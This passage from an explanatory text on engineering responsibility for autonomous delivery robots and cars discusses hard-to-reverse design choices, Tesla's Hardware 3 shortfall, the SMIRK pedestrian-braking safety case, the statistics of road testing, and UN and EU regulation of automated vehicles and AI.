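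Companies can also commit in stages, since pausing a small trial is much easier than withdrawing robots from many cities. They might run 20 robots in one district, then 200, before ordering 2,000, and decide beforehand what would stop the next order. In 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused a trial of Starship's robots after a wheelchair user reported that one had blocked the dropped kerb she needed to get off the road.

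But a small trial mostly reveals common problems. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the ultrasonic sensor, that one robot in 800 will seriously injure somebody during its working life. If the company ran 20 trial robots until they wore out, it would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing such an injury. With 200 robots the chance would be 22%. Staged commitment therefore works well for common problems such as blocked kerbs, but it is a poor way to find rare injury risks, which engineers have to look for by analysis and testing.

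The dilemma can also become an excuse, because somebody often sees the danger early. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) collects cases, including asbestos, in which warnings came long before governments acted. Uber's test drivers also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Engineers can fairly plead ignorance when the public uses a robot in a way nobody imagined, but that defence is weak when a camera works poorly in the dark.

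### Digital sovereignty

Berger applies a similar concern to everyday software decisions, using the term "digital sovereignty". The 2020 Berlin Declaration, a statement by EU governments, had used the term for the ability of citizens and public administrations to make their own decisions in the digital world. In Berger's definition for software engineering, digital sovereignty concerns near-term decisions about a system, during development and operation, that may constrain people's long-term freedom to decide about that system. His examples cover most layers of a connected device.

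| Choice | How it may limit later decisions |
|---|---|
| Software licence | Some licences let a company do almost anything with the code, while others require it to share its changes, and replacing the code later takes work |
| Data | Engineers may not notice what they failed to collect, and correcting a skewed dataset is hard once the device is in use |
| Third-party component | The device depends on another project's release schedule, long-term plans and handling of bugs |
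| Cloud service | Moving to another provider, or back to the company's own computers, may be difficult |
| AI coding tool | Generated code may have an unclear legal status, clash with the rest of the design, or run too slowly on a small device |
| Digital twin | A software model of the device may rest on old data or false assumptions |

Engineers usually use a digital twin, a model of a physical device, to monitor and diagnose that device. Berger notes that a twin may also become part of how the device works, for example when a cloud model plans a self-driving car's route using traffic information from nearby cars. An error in the model then affects where the car goes, and engineers can no longer switch the model off without providing another way to plan the route.

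Berger leaves methods for handling this responsibility to future research. He does not rank his examples by how hard they are to reverse, though they differ a lot in this respect. Code from an AI tool is mostly ordinary technical debt. Coding agents can now do much of the rewriting, but they can't recover data that nobody recorded or replace a camera. As software gets easier to rewrite, engineers should probably focus more of their caution on hardware, data and approvals.

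### Is there a duty to keep choices open?

When a design keeps choices open, it matters whose choices they are. The Berlin Declaration is about citizens and public bodies, while Berger's definition is about decisions over a software system, which usually belong to a company. A manufacturer that can remotely change every robot it has sold keeps its own options open, partly by reducing its customers' control over robots they thought they owned.

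Nobody can keep every option open either. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* argues that complete independence is neither possible nor sensible, and that having several alternatives may be enough. A robot company that made its own chips, maps and cloud servers would depend on fewer suppliers, but the extra work would probably prevent it from ever finishing a robot.

An engineer owes her employer competent advice. If a cheaper computer would rule out upgrading to a better detector in three years, she should tell the managers before they choose the computer. If they understand this and choose it anyway, and only the company's money is at stake, she has done her job.

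The manufacturer owes its customers what it sold them. If it sells a robot with only its current features, it generally need not design it to support future ones. If it charges for a feature that does not exist yet, it should ensure the robot can still support that feature or refund the money, and contract or consumer law may require this.

Pedestrians have a stronger but narrower claim. They have an interest in whether the company can find out why a robot hit someone, stop the other robots and correct the fault, but not in whether it can change cloud providers. If a company can foresee the need for these safety capabilities and provide them at reasonable cost, leaving them out looks like a failure of ordinary care. So there is a good case for a duty to preserve the means of correcting foreseeable dangers, though probably no general duty to keep future choices open.

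The duty to keep a design flexible can conflict with other goals. *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps* (Indykov, 2025) combined literature reviews with interviews and a study of four companies, and found that measures to improve one quality of machine-learning software usually have side effects on others. Making a system more flexible can make it harder to test. A robot with ten independent on/off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, and a team that tests five of them knows little about the rest.

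Safety sometimes depends on removing an option. If a delivery robot's gearbox cannot turn the wheels faster than walking pace, no hacker, careless update or impatient manager can make the robot drive faster. An engineer who replaced that gearbox with an adjustable software limit would let the company change the robot's top speed, but would leave the public less protected.

### Sensors, computers and the fallback

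Many software teams keep short "architecture decision records", in which they write down what they decided, what alternatives they considered and what consequences they expected. For decisions that are hard to reverse, a careful engineer would add what the choice rules out and what evidence should make the team reconsider it.

Software cannot recover details that a camera never captured, so the choice of sensors limits what the system can detect. With the same field of view, a camera with four times as many pixels puts twice as many across a pedestrian's width, so a detector could recognise the pedestrian from twice as far away if pixels were the only limit. A robot built without a lidar mount or the necessary wiring may have to rely on cameras for its entire service life. The engineer should record the smallest object the robot must detect, the distance, the light and weather conditions,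 and the margin the chosen sensor leaves. The record should also list the sensors the team rejected and whether the reason was safety or price.

A computer that is just fast enough at launch rules out larger models later. Suppose the robot must process each image within 100 milliseconds and its detector takes 90. A more accurate detector that takes 120 would be too slow. The team also could not run a new detector silently beside the old one to compare their results. But a bigger computer costs more, produces more heat and drains the battery faster. The record should give the load that engineers measured on the finished board in the worst conditions, such as a crowded street on a hot day, because a supplier's rated figure may be too optimistic. It should also list any future features that the sales department has promised.

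An independent fallback controller is a separate computer that makes the device safe when the main one fails. Engineers can rarely add one by software update, since it needs its own power and its own connection to the brakes, and perhaps its own sensors. How much it has to do depends on the machine. A sidewalk robot can usually stop, though stopping in the middle of a crossing can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors could fall on someone, and a robotaxi on a motorway may need to steer to the hard shoulder, which requires working sensors. The engineer should list the failures the fallback covers and every part it shares with the main system, because the failure of a shared part, such as a battery, can disable both controllers.

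### Cloud, records and updates

Functions that run in the cloud are easy to improve, because engineers can replace a model on a server without touching the robot. But these functions respond more slowly and depend on the network. At 3 metres per second, a robot that waits 300 milliseconds for a response travels 90 centimetres before it can react, so obstacle detection should run on the robot. Route planning can usually tolerate the delay. A company that saves money by fitting a weak onboard computer may never be able to move the cloud functions onto the robot. Its engineers should write down which functions must work without a connection, for how long, and what the robot does when the connection drops.

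What a system logs determines which questions anyone can answer later. A robot with six cameras, each producing 5 megabits of compressed video per second (an invented but plausible figure), generates 13.5 gigabytes an hour. Few companies will want to keep all of it, and filming passers-by raises privacy problems. A common compromise is to overwrite the video continuously and save only the minutes around an important event.

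It is difficult to decide which events are important enough to record. If hard braking triggers the recording, the robot saves encounters with pedestrians it detected late but not with those it never detected. A sensible design would also save a random sample, and let a remote assistant or a member of the public who reports a problem trigger a recording. The engineer should document the triggers, how long the robot keeps each kind of data, and which failures would not be recorded. Each recording also needs the software version and an accurate time, or investigators may be unable to match it to the software and the event involved.

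The EU's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) requires manufacturers to design connected products so that users can get the data the products generate in use easily, securely and free of charge, in a common machine-readable format. Where relevant and technically feasible, users must be able to get the data directly from the product. This requirement applies to products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, though many small manufacturers are exempt. For example, a restaurant that buys a delivery robot could get the robot's battery data and give it to an independent repairer.

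The Act is much less useful for accident investigation. It covers only data that the manufacturer designed the product to make retrievable, so it does not require anyone to record near misses. A "user" is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it or receives a related service, which excludes a pedestrian hit by the product. The pedestrian would have to ask a court to order disclosure, and the court could not order a company to disclose data that was never recorded. The Act also places the obligation to provide data access on companies, not on the engineers they employ.

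Whether engineers can update the device affects all the other software decisions. A safe update needs enough storage to hold both the old and new versions, in case the new one fails to start. Leaving out a few dollars' worth of memory can therefore make every later update riskier. The device also needs a way to check that the software comes from the manufacturer, usually with a cryptographic key built into the hardware. Some small parts, such as motor microcontrollers, may have no remote update path. That can be a deliberate protection, but it can also mean that a wrong braking limit can't be corrected until a technician visits. The engineer should record which parts the company can update, who holds the keys, and which parts the team chose not to make updatable.

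### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla's older cars are a large and well-documented example of hardware limiting later software. From 2019, Tesla sold cars with a computer called Hardware 3 and told buyers that the cars had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving" (Electrek, 2026). Some customers paid up to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a software package that was supposed to eventually let the car drive without supervision. Tesla had already sold the same future capability with the previous computer, which also proved inadequate, and had then fitted Hardware 3 to those cars (Electrek, 2025).

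In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for people who had bought FSD. That October its finance chief said Tesla had not completely given up on Hardware 3. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026 Musk said Hardware 3 could not achieve unsupervised driving and that about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras to do so. Tesla offered FSD buyers a retrofit or a discount on a newer car. Musk said service centres would be too slow for the retrofits and suggested building small factories in large cities, but gave no date.

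The main bottleneck was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. The chip has to read a neural network's parameters from memory to process each set of camera images. Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that Hardware 3 has only an eighth of the effective bandwidth of its successor, AI4, although Tesla had planned for a third. He attributed the shortfall to a flaw in a part of the chip that another company designed. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) lists rated bandwidths of 68 gigabytes per second for Hardware 3 and 224 for AI4, and cites a calculation that Hardware 3 actually achieves about 28.

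As a rough illustration, suppose a chip had to read every parameter of a network 30 times a second. If it could read 28 gigabytes per second, the network could be about 0.9 gigabytes; at 224 gigabytes per second, it could be about 7.5 gigabytes. Real chips keep some parameters close to the processor, so their actual limits differ, but slow memory can still hold back a fast processor. Engineers can shrink a network to fit, but it usually performs worse. Hardware 3 cars now run a reduced version called FSD v14 Lite, while AI4 cars run v15, which Tesla designed to recognise hazards better and need fewer interventions. A chip chosen before 2019 therefore still affects how well Hardware 3 cars recognise hazards.

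Hardware 3 might have been inadequate even without the flaw. Its planned bandwidth was less than a third of AI4's, and customers' AI4 cars still need supervision. Tesla's more basic mistake was to promise that the hardware was sufficient before anyone knew how much computing unsupervised driving would require, and the company was mainly responsible for that promise. The engineers' share of the responsibility depends on when they measured the real bandwidth and whom they told, but Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the problem. If engineers found it early and managers kept selling the package, the managers bear far more responsibility than if nobody tested the chip properly.

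*Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company passed over a popular question about free upgrades. In December, Musk made an offer less generous than a free retrofit: FSD buyers could transfer the package to a new Tesla and get a discount on the car. According to WinFuture, he gave no amount or starting date and announced no retrofit. More than 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a Dutch-based group that is preparing legal action.

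A retrofit may be technically possible. A Chinese report, 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026), describes enthusiasts who put the newer computer into a 2022 Model 3. Adapters let them keep the camera cables, but every camera needed replacing because the old ones have 1.2 megapixels and the new ones have 5. The car drove normally and its first new camera worked. This result is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that the newest self-driving software would run safely on the car.

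### What spare capacity is worth

An analyst cited in the same Chinese report estimates that an official retrofit would cost $3,000 to $5,000 per car. WinFuture cites an estimate that only about 300,000 owners of Hardware 3 cars bought FSD, or 7.5% of the 4 million cars. Retrofitting their cars at $4,000 each would cost $1.2 billion, or $300 for each of the 4 million cars. By these estimates, fitting better hardware at the start would have saved Tesla money only if it had added less than $300 to the cost of each car.

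However, a design team has to pay for spare capacity immediately, without knowing whether it will help. Spare capacity is worth buying if

C < q × R × p ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ

where C is its cost per device, q is the share of devices that would otherwise need a retrofit, R is the cost of each retrofit, and p is the probability that the spare capacity turns out to be both necessary and sufficient. The last part of the formula allows for the delay, since money that a company spends in t years costs it less today at a yearly discount rate of d.

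If p is 50%, the retrofit comes six years later and the discount rate is 5%, the limit falls from $300 to about $112 per car. Tesla probably could not have bought a much better computer and better cameras for $112, so the cheaper hardware was defensible on these assumptions, though the promise to every buyer was not. If each FSD buyer could demand a refund of $15,000, the highest price Tesla charged for it, the limit would rise to about $420.

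A company that operates its own delivery robots, by contrast, would probably want to upgrade all of them. With q at 100% and the other figures unchanged, spare capacity would be worth up to about $1,490 per robot. In practice R would probably be lower, because the robots return to a depot and the company doesn't need a customer's permission to open them.

Making the hardware easier to replace may be a better investment than making it more powerful. Suppose standard connectors and a little extra space would cut the cost of each Tesla retrofit by $1,000. With the same probability, delay and discount rate, they would be worth about $28 per car, which could well be more than they cost. The team also wouldn't have to guess in 2019 how much computing power a car would need in 2026.

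The formula counts only the manufacturer's costs. Before its retrofit, a device may run software that recognises hazards less well than the newest version, and the people around it bear that risk. If engineers expect the difference to cause injuries, they should add that expected harm to the right-hand side, as a court applying Learned Hand's test would.

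## Operating limits, training data and the safety case

The harm a device may cause depends on where it operates and what it fails to detect, and engineers have to estimate both before anyone has used it. They usually start by listing hazards and setting operating limits. They use these to derive requirements for the data and the model, then test both against those requirements. The results go into the safety case, the argument that the device is acceptably safe.

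Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the best example is a research project called SMIRK. Swedish companies and researchers built this emergency braking system in a driving simulator to stop a car automatically before it hits a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and data. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car.

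### Hazards and their causes

In a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two ways the brake could hurt someone. It could fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for no reason, which engineers call ghost braking. Failing to brake is more likely to kill, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. A delivery robot has similar hazards, since it could hit a pedestrian or stop suddenly in the middle of a crossing, but it has no driver on board to brake if it fails to.

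Engineers then look for causes. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken radar or a software bug that makes the brake act in a way its designers didn't intend. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a design that is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing has broken. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) cites an example from that standard, in which a detector ignores a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

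The collision in Tempe resulted largely from the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, one that arises without a malfunction. The sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software discarded her tracking history and delayed braking because engineers had designed it to. A team that looked only for malfunctions could have tested the car for years without finding the problem. ISO 21448 requires engineers to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and to search for unknown ones. It covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

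Learned components fit badly into ISO 26262 because it relies on tracing code back to written requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It adds safety requirements for the learned model, a managed life cycle for datasets, and an argument that the model's remaining errors are acceptable. According to Gu and colleagues, it even covers whether the training and test data include enough people of different sizes, ages and poses.

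All three documents are for road vehicles. A maker of delivery robots might instead use UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case. The National Academies committee cites it as a good example.

### Setting the operating limits

The SMIRK team made its operational design domain as small as it could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields. The sun is overhead, the sensors are clean and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even for this restricted domain, the safety case needed 34 items, from requirements to test logs.

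Narrow limits make a device easier to test, but something has to keep the device within them. The National Academies committee suggests a detector that detects when a device has left its operational design domain. This detector can be wrong, particularly if a robot has to use a rain-covered camera to detect whether the rain is too heavy for the camera to work.

SMIRK's team trained a second neural network to recognise images unlike the training data. When given the whole image, the network showed promise at detecting nightfall or thick fog, but it missed a strange object on the road because the background filled most of the picture. The team therefore limited its input to the area around each detected object. This made it better at rejecting traffic cones, but a real product would need another way to detect nightfall.

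Widening the operating limits later takes a lot of work. Gu and colleagues judged SMIRK's data unrepresentative of a city junction because no image contained more than one pedestrian. They added groups of up to three people walking in line from either side, with different gaps and starting times. These groups alone produced 104 crossing patterns, none of which included prams, dogs or people who turn back halfway.

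### Turning a hazard into numbers

The team organised its work using AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers often must return to an earlier stage when a test fails.

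The hardest part is turning "don't hit people" into a requirement engineers can measure. SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the learned detector has to classify it as a pedestrian or not. The team set numerical limits for this step. For example, the detector had to be right at least 93% of the time within 80 metres and miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

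The 93% figure comes from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance. SMIRK's team adopted it and checked in simulation that the brake worked well enough with it, but did not derive the figure from an acceptable number of injuries. AMLAS leaves it to experts and regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

On a real product, engineers should start from the acceptable risk and work back to the error rate. Suppose a robot company will accept at most one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million road crossings (the figures are invented). Somebody steps into the robot's path in one crossing out of 1,000, and an independent emergency sensor misses one such person in 100. The detector can then miss at most one in 100 of these people, because

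1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

If heavy rain makes the sensor and the detector fail together, the detector has to be much better than it would if they failed independently. Some errors also matter more than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is far less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, although an ordinary accuracy score counts each as one error.

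### What the training data must contain

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Training data are relevant when they resemble what the device will encounter. SMIRK's images all had to show a road from the height of the car's camera. The images used to train the Egyptian delivery robot's detector would have failed this requirement because they were taken from a car.

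Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain. The SMIRK team generated pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at many angles and speeds, and sometimes partly out of view.

Accuracy mostly concerns labels. Each box that marks a pedestrian in SMIRK's data had to contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Careful labelling can reduce a model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled medical images. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

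Balance concerns how often each kind of case appears in the data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. The right balance is not always obvious. Children and teenagers account for 27% of pedestrian accidents in Sweden but only 12% of pedestrian deaths. SMIRK's team roughly matched their share of deaths, then added more women to reduce a possible gender bias.

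Engineers have had published guidance to check these things since at least 2021. This further weakens the claim, in the book chapter on programmers' criminal liability, that programmers know too little about training data to have a duty to check it.

Engineers also have to decide how much data is enough. The National Academies committee recommends plotting the model's accuracy against the amount of training data and extending the curve to estimate how much more the team needs. At some point, adding another safeguard may cost less than collecting another million images. The committee also wants a separate test team to write its own data requirements, because a test set based on the developers' list will omit anything they forgot, such as wheelchairs.

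SMIRK's developers trained the detector on three simulated adults in ordinary or business clothes. A different company ran the final tests, using a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom were in the training data.

### What the tests found

SMIRK's second neural network checked for anomalies. If an object looked too different from the training data, the system did not brake for it. The table compares the detector's results in the final tests with and without this check.

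| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, even though the team had chosen its settings to meet that limit on earlier data. Many of the errors involved pyramids, a shape missing from the training data. In other cases, the detector found a child but drew a badly fitting box, which counts as a false detection even though braking would have been right.

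The anomaly check solved this problem but made the system miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues report that the system still met every requirement. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image runs, but their results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% is therefore within the table's limit but fails the written requirement. The discrepancy may be a simple slip, but a reviewer should catch such errors.

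The average also doesn't show which pedestrians the system missed. The check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. This may be because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. All three test pedestrians walked through the same scenes, so the worker should appear in about a third of the close images. If so, the system missed him in about 8% of those images, more than the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately, as the weakest group, but not the worker.

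The car takes ten images a second, so it can miss a pedestrian in one image and still detect them in another. The team therefore also ran the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. These covered every pair of conditions, such as "child" and "far away", at least once. SMIRK braked every time, including in all four encounters with the construction worker. It also ignored every cone, cube and other shape in 13 further scenarios.

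In two of the 25 encounters, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, it slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the collision. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit them at nearly its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. That is reasonable for a driver's aid, which cannot always prevent a collision, but a driverless robot would also need to be required to slow down where someone might run out.

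A driverless machine would also need to respond differently when the anomaly check flags an object. SMIRK leaves the decision to the driver when it does not recognise an object. The National Academies committee recommends that an autonomous vehicle slow down and gather more information when it is uncertain. A delivery robot should therefore be cautious around an unfamiliar object instead of continuing as normal.

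### From evidence to argument

According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence, such as a test result, supports the claim.

SMIRK's top claim is that its pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. Following AMLAS, the team divided this claim into smaller ones, including that the requirements are valid, the data are sufficient and the model works on data it was not trained on. A diagram connects each claim to its evidence. A reader who doubts that the data are complete can trace that claim to a chart of the distances at which pedestrians appear.

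AMLAS covers only the learned component. As the diagram also shows, it assumes that the team has already identified the right hazards. If the team missed a hazard in the workshop, the car could be dangerous even if every claim below that assumption is true.

Borg and colleagues list several remaining doubts. The simulator contains only what somebody programs into it, so the detector has encountered very few objects other than pedestrians. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature. The anomaly check is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. The detector also missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly out of view at the edge of the image, and the anomaly check raised that figure to 22%.

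Another problem was legal. The companies were so reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability that the team removed most of the record of which partner had done what, even though the document was meant to make safety work traceable. A manufacturer cannot do this with a real product, because investigators would need to know who set a limit and who approved it.

Even careful engineers will be left with some doubts, because they can test whether a detector notices unfamiliar objects only with objects they have thought of. The National Academies committee concludes that engineers cannot check before deployment whether those objects are representative of the surprises the device will meet.

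### Why driving alone cannot prove safety

Engineers can't judge how safe the device is by putting it on the road and counting accidents, because serious accidents are too rare.

As with the AI-written motor code, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability of failure in each one. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is exactly 5%:

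(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

Suppose a company wants to show that its delivery robots kill someone less than once in a billion road crossings. It would need three billion crossings without a death. At 125,000 crossings a day, that would take about 66 years.

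The same problem arises with cars. To show that its cars are safer than the US average, a company needs them to drive 222 million miles without a death. A thousand test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take almost four and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 351 million miles.

A good car could easily fail this test. A car twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of completing 222 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

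The rule also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble future use. A thousand crossings of the same quiet street in June are not independent, and they are weak evidence of how the system will perform at a busy junction in January. The same conditions apply to test images. SMIRK's final test used 208,884 images, but they came from only 1,888 simulated scenes with three different pedestrians, and neighbouring images were almost identical.

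Engineers can reduce the number of trials they need by testing components separately. If a collision requires both the detector and an emergency sensor to fail, each needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together less than once in a million times, which would take about three million trials to show directly. The team then has to defend the assumption of independence, for example by testing both in heavy rain. A realistic simulation can also produce thousands of dangerous encounters that would be rare on a real street or unethical to stage there.

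Road testing is still essential because it reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate. But it can provide only part of the evidence about rare, fatal failures, and the safety case has to explain how the road-test results combine with the other evidence.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The company that writes the safety case usually also wants to sell the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

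The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

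Defenders of safety cases reply that bad ones are a reason for better review. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people who run the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Some engineers also write possible objections into the argument, and must answer each one or admit that they can't.

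The alternatives have similar problems. A fixed test is harder to dispute, but a company can design its product to cheat on it, as Volkswagen did. A checklist covers only the dangers its writers knew about, which is a serious weakness for machines that learn.

The objection still applies, because better documents do not change the company's incentives. SMIRK's team had little commercial reason to exaggerate and published everything, yet its reviewers came from the same organisations that built the system, and the inconsistent 1% and 3% limits remained uncorrected. A manufacturer with a launch date to meet is likely to do worse unless somebody outside the product team can reject the safety case.

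Individual engineers can help by setting the pass marks before they see the results and recording any later change with a reason. They should report failed tests as well as passed ones. An engineer who quietly raises a limit from 1% to 3% so that the model passes no longer has a well-founded belief that the software is safe.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators are now making the safety case a condition of approval. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive without human help. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must show their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human.

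One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the EU. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, can also work in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

Both require a safety management system, meaning the processes a company uses to find risks, assign responsibilities and check its own work. An auditor must examine this system. Uber's test group in Tempe had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so it would have had trouble passing such an audit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present the results in a safety case. Other provisions cover monitoring and data recording after launch.

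The rules rely more on these documents than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the forum's Japanese co-chair for the project explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This suits machines whose dangerous situations nobody can list in full. However, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same vehicle, since "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or extra tests. Their ability to judge whether an argument is sound, rather than just well written, will depend on the experts they employ.

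Much of an engineering team's work is explaining how it chose its test scenarios and why these cover the situations the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet. The team also has to show that its simulator is credible. GlobalAutoRegs lists a June 2026 proposal that would require engineers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool.

Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and countries have six months from the notice to object. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also require a safety management system and documents showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. In the United States, the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA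 is only collecting comments, until July 2027, on *voluntary* guidance that may include chapters on both subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It was not written for sidewalk robots, and it does not cover drones or care robots.

### The EU AI Act and machinery

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to AI in general and sets its strictest design rules for "high-risk" systems. AI in a product usually counts as high-risk if it performs a safety function and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product.

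The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, which is close to what AMLAS requires. The company must also document the design, make the system keep logs, let people oversee it, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These obligations fall on the company rather than its engineers, though the engineers will produce most of the evidence.

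The requirements were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Even then, the high-risk requirements will not apply directly to cars and lorries. The AI Act leaves these to vehicle approval law, and the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly, so AI requirements will apply to it through the EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230). A delivery robot would probably count as machinery, while a care robot sold as a medical device could still fall directly under the AI Act.

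| Rules | Start date | What engineers have to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, for road vehicles | Late January 2027 at the earliest | A safety case, reasons for the choice of scenarios, and evidence that simulations are credible |
| EU Machinery Regulation, for most robots | 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment that includes foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour, and evidence for an outside assessor if a safety function keeps learning |
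| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | Risk management, checks on training data, technical documents, logs, and tests of accuracy and robustness |

A robot maker therefore cannot wait until 2028. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is arguable whether this wording covers a pedestrian detector that is trained only in the laboratory and does not change once the robot is on the street. A cautious team would settle this with an assessor before finishing the design, since it may otherwise have to collect the evidence again.

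The delay also means that, until August 2028, a patient injured by a care robot generally cannot use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to make a court presume that the robot was defective under the new Product Liability Directive. The patient can still ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its tests. A safety case that omitted the failed tests would then be strong evidence against the manufacturer.

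## Monitoring devices in service and relying on remote human help

A safety case rests on assumptions that can turn out false after release. For example, the earlier limit of one collision in 10 million crossings was based on the assumption that somebody steps into the robot's path once in 1,000 crossings. If this actually happens once in 300, the expected rate rises to one collision in 3 million crossings, even though the detector works as well as before. Engineers will notice the change only if they wrote the assumption down as a number and kept counting these events in the fleet's records.

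### What to watch after release

Drift is a change in the world or in the incoming data that makes a trained model less accurate than when engineers tested it. In covariate drift the inputs change, for example when electric scooters appear on the pavement. In concept drift the correct output for the same input changes. If a city starts to allow cycling on pavements, a bicycle at the kerb looks the same as before but is more likely to turn into the robot's path.

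A model can get worse without causing an obvious fault. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that processor load and memory use can stay normal while this happens. Engineers also can't measure accuracy directly in service, because nobody labels the robot's sensor data as it drives. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often the camera and the lidar disagree.

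Suppose they disagreed on 1% of objects during testing, and now disagree on 1.6% of a sample of 10,000. For a sample that size, the standard error of the original rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The rise is six times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. It might still be harmless, for example if the lidar has started to pick up falling leaves, so somebody has to look at the recordings.

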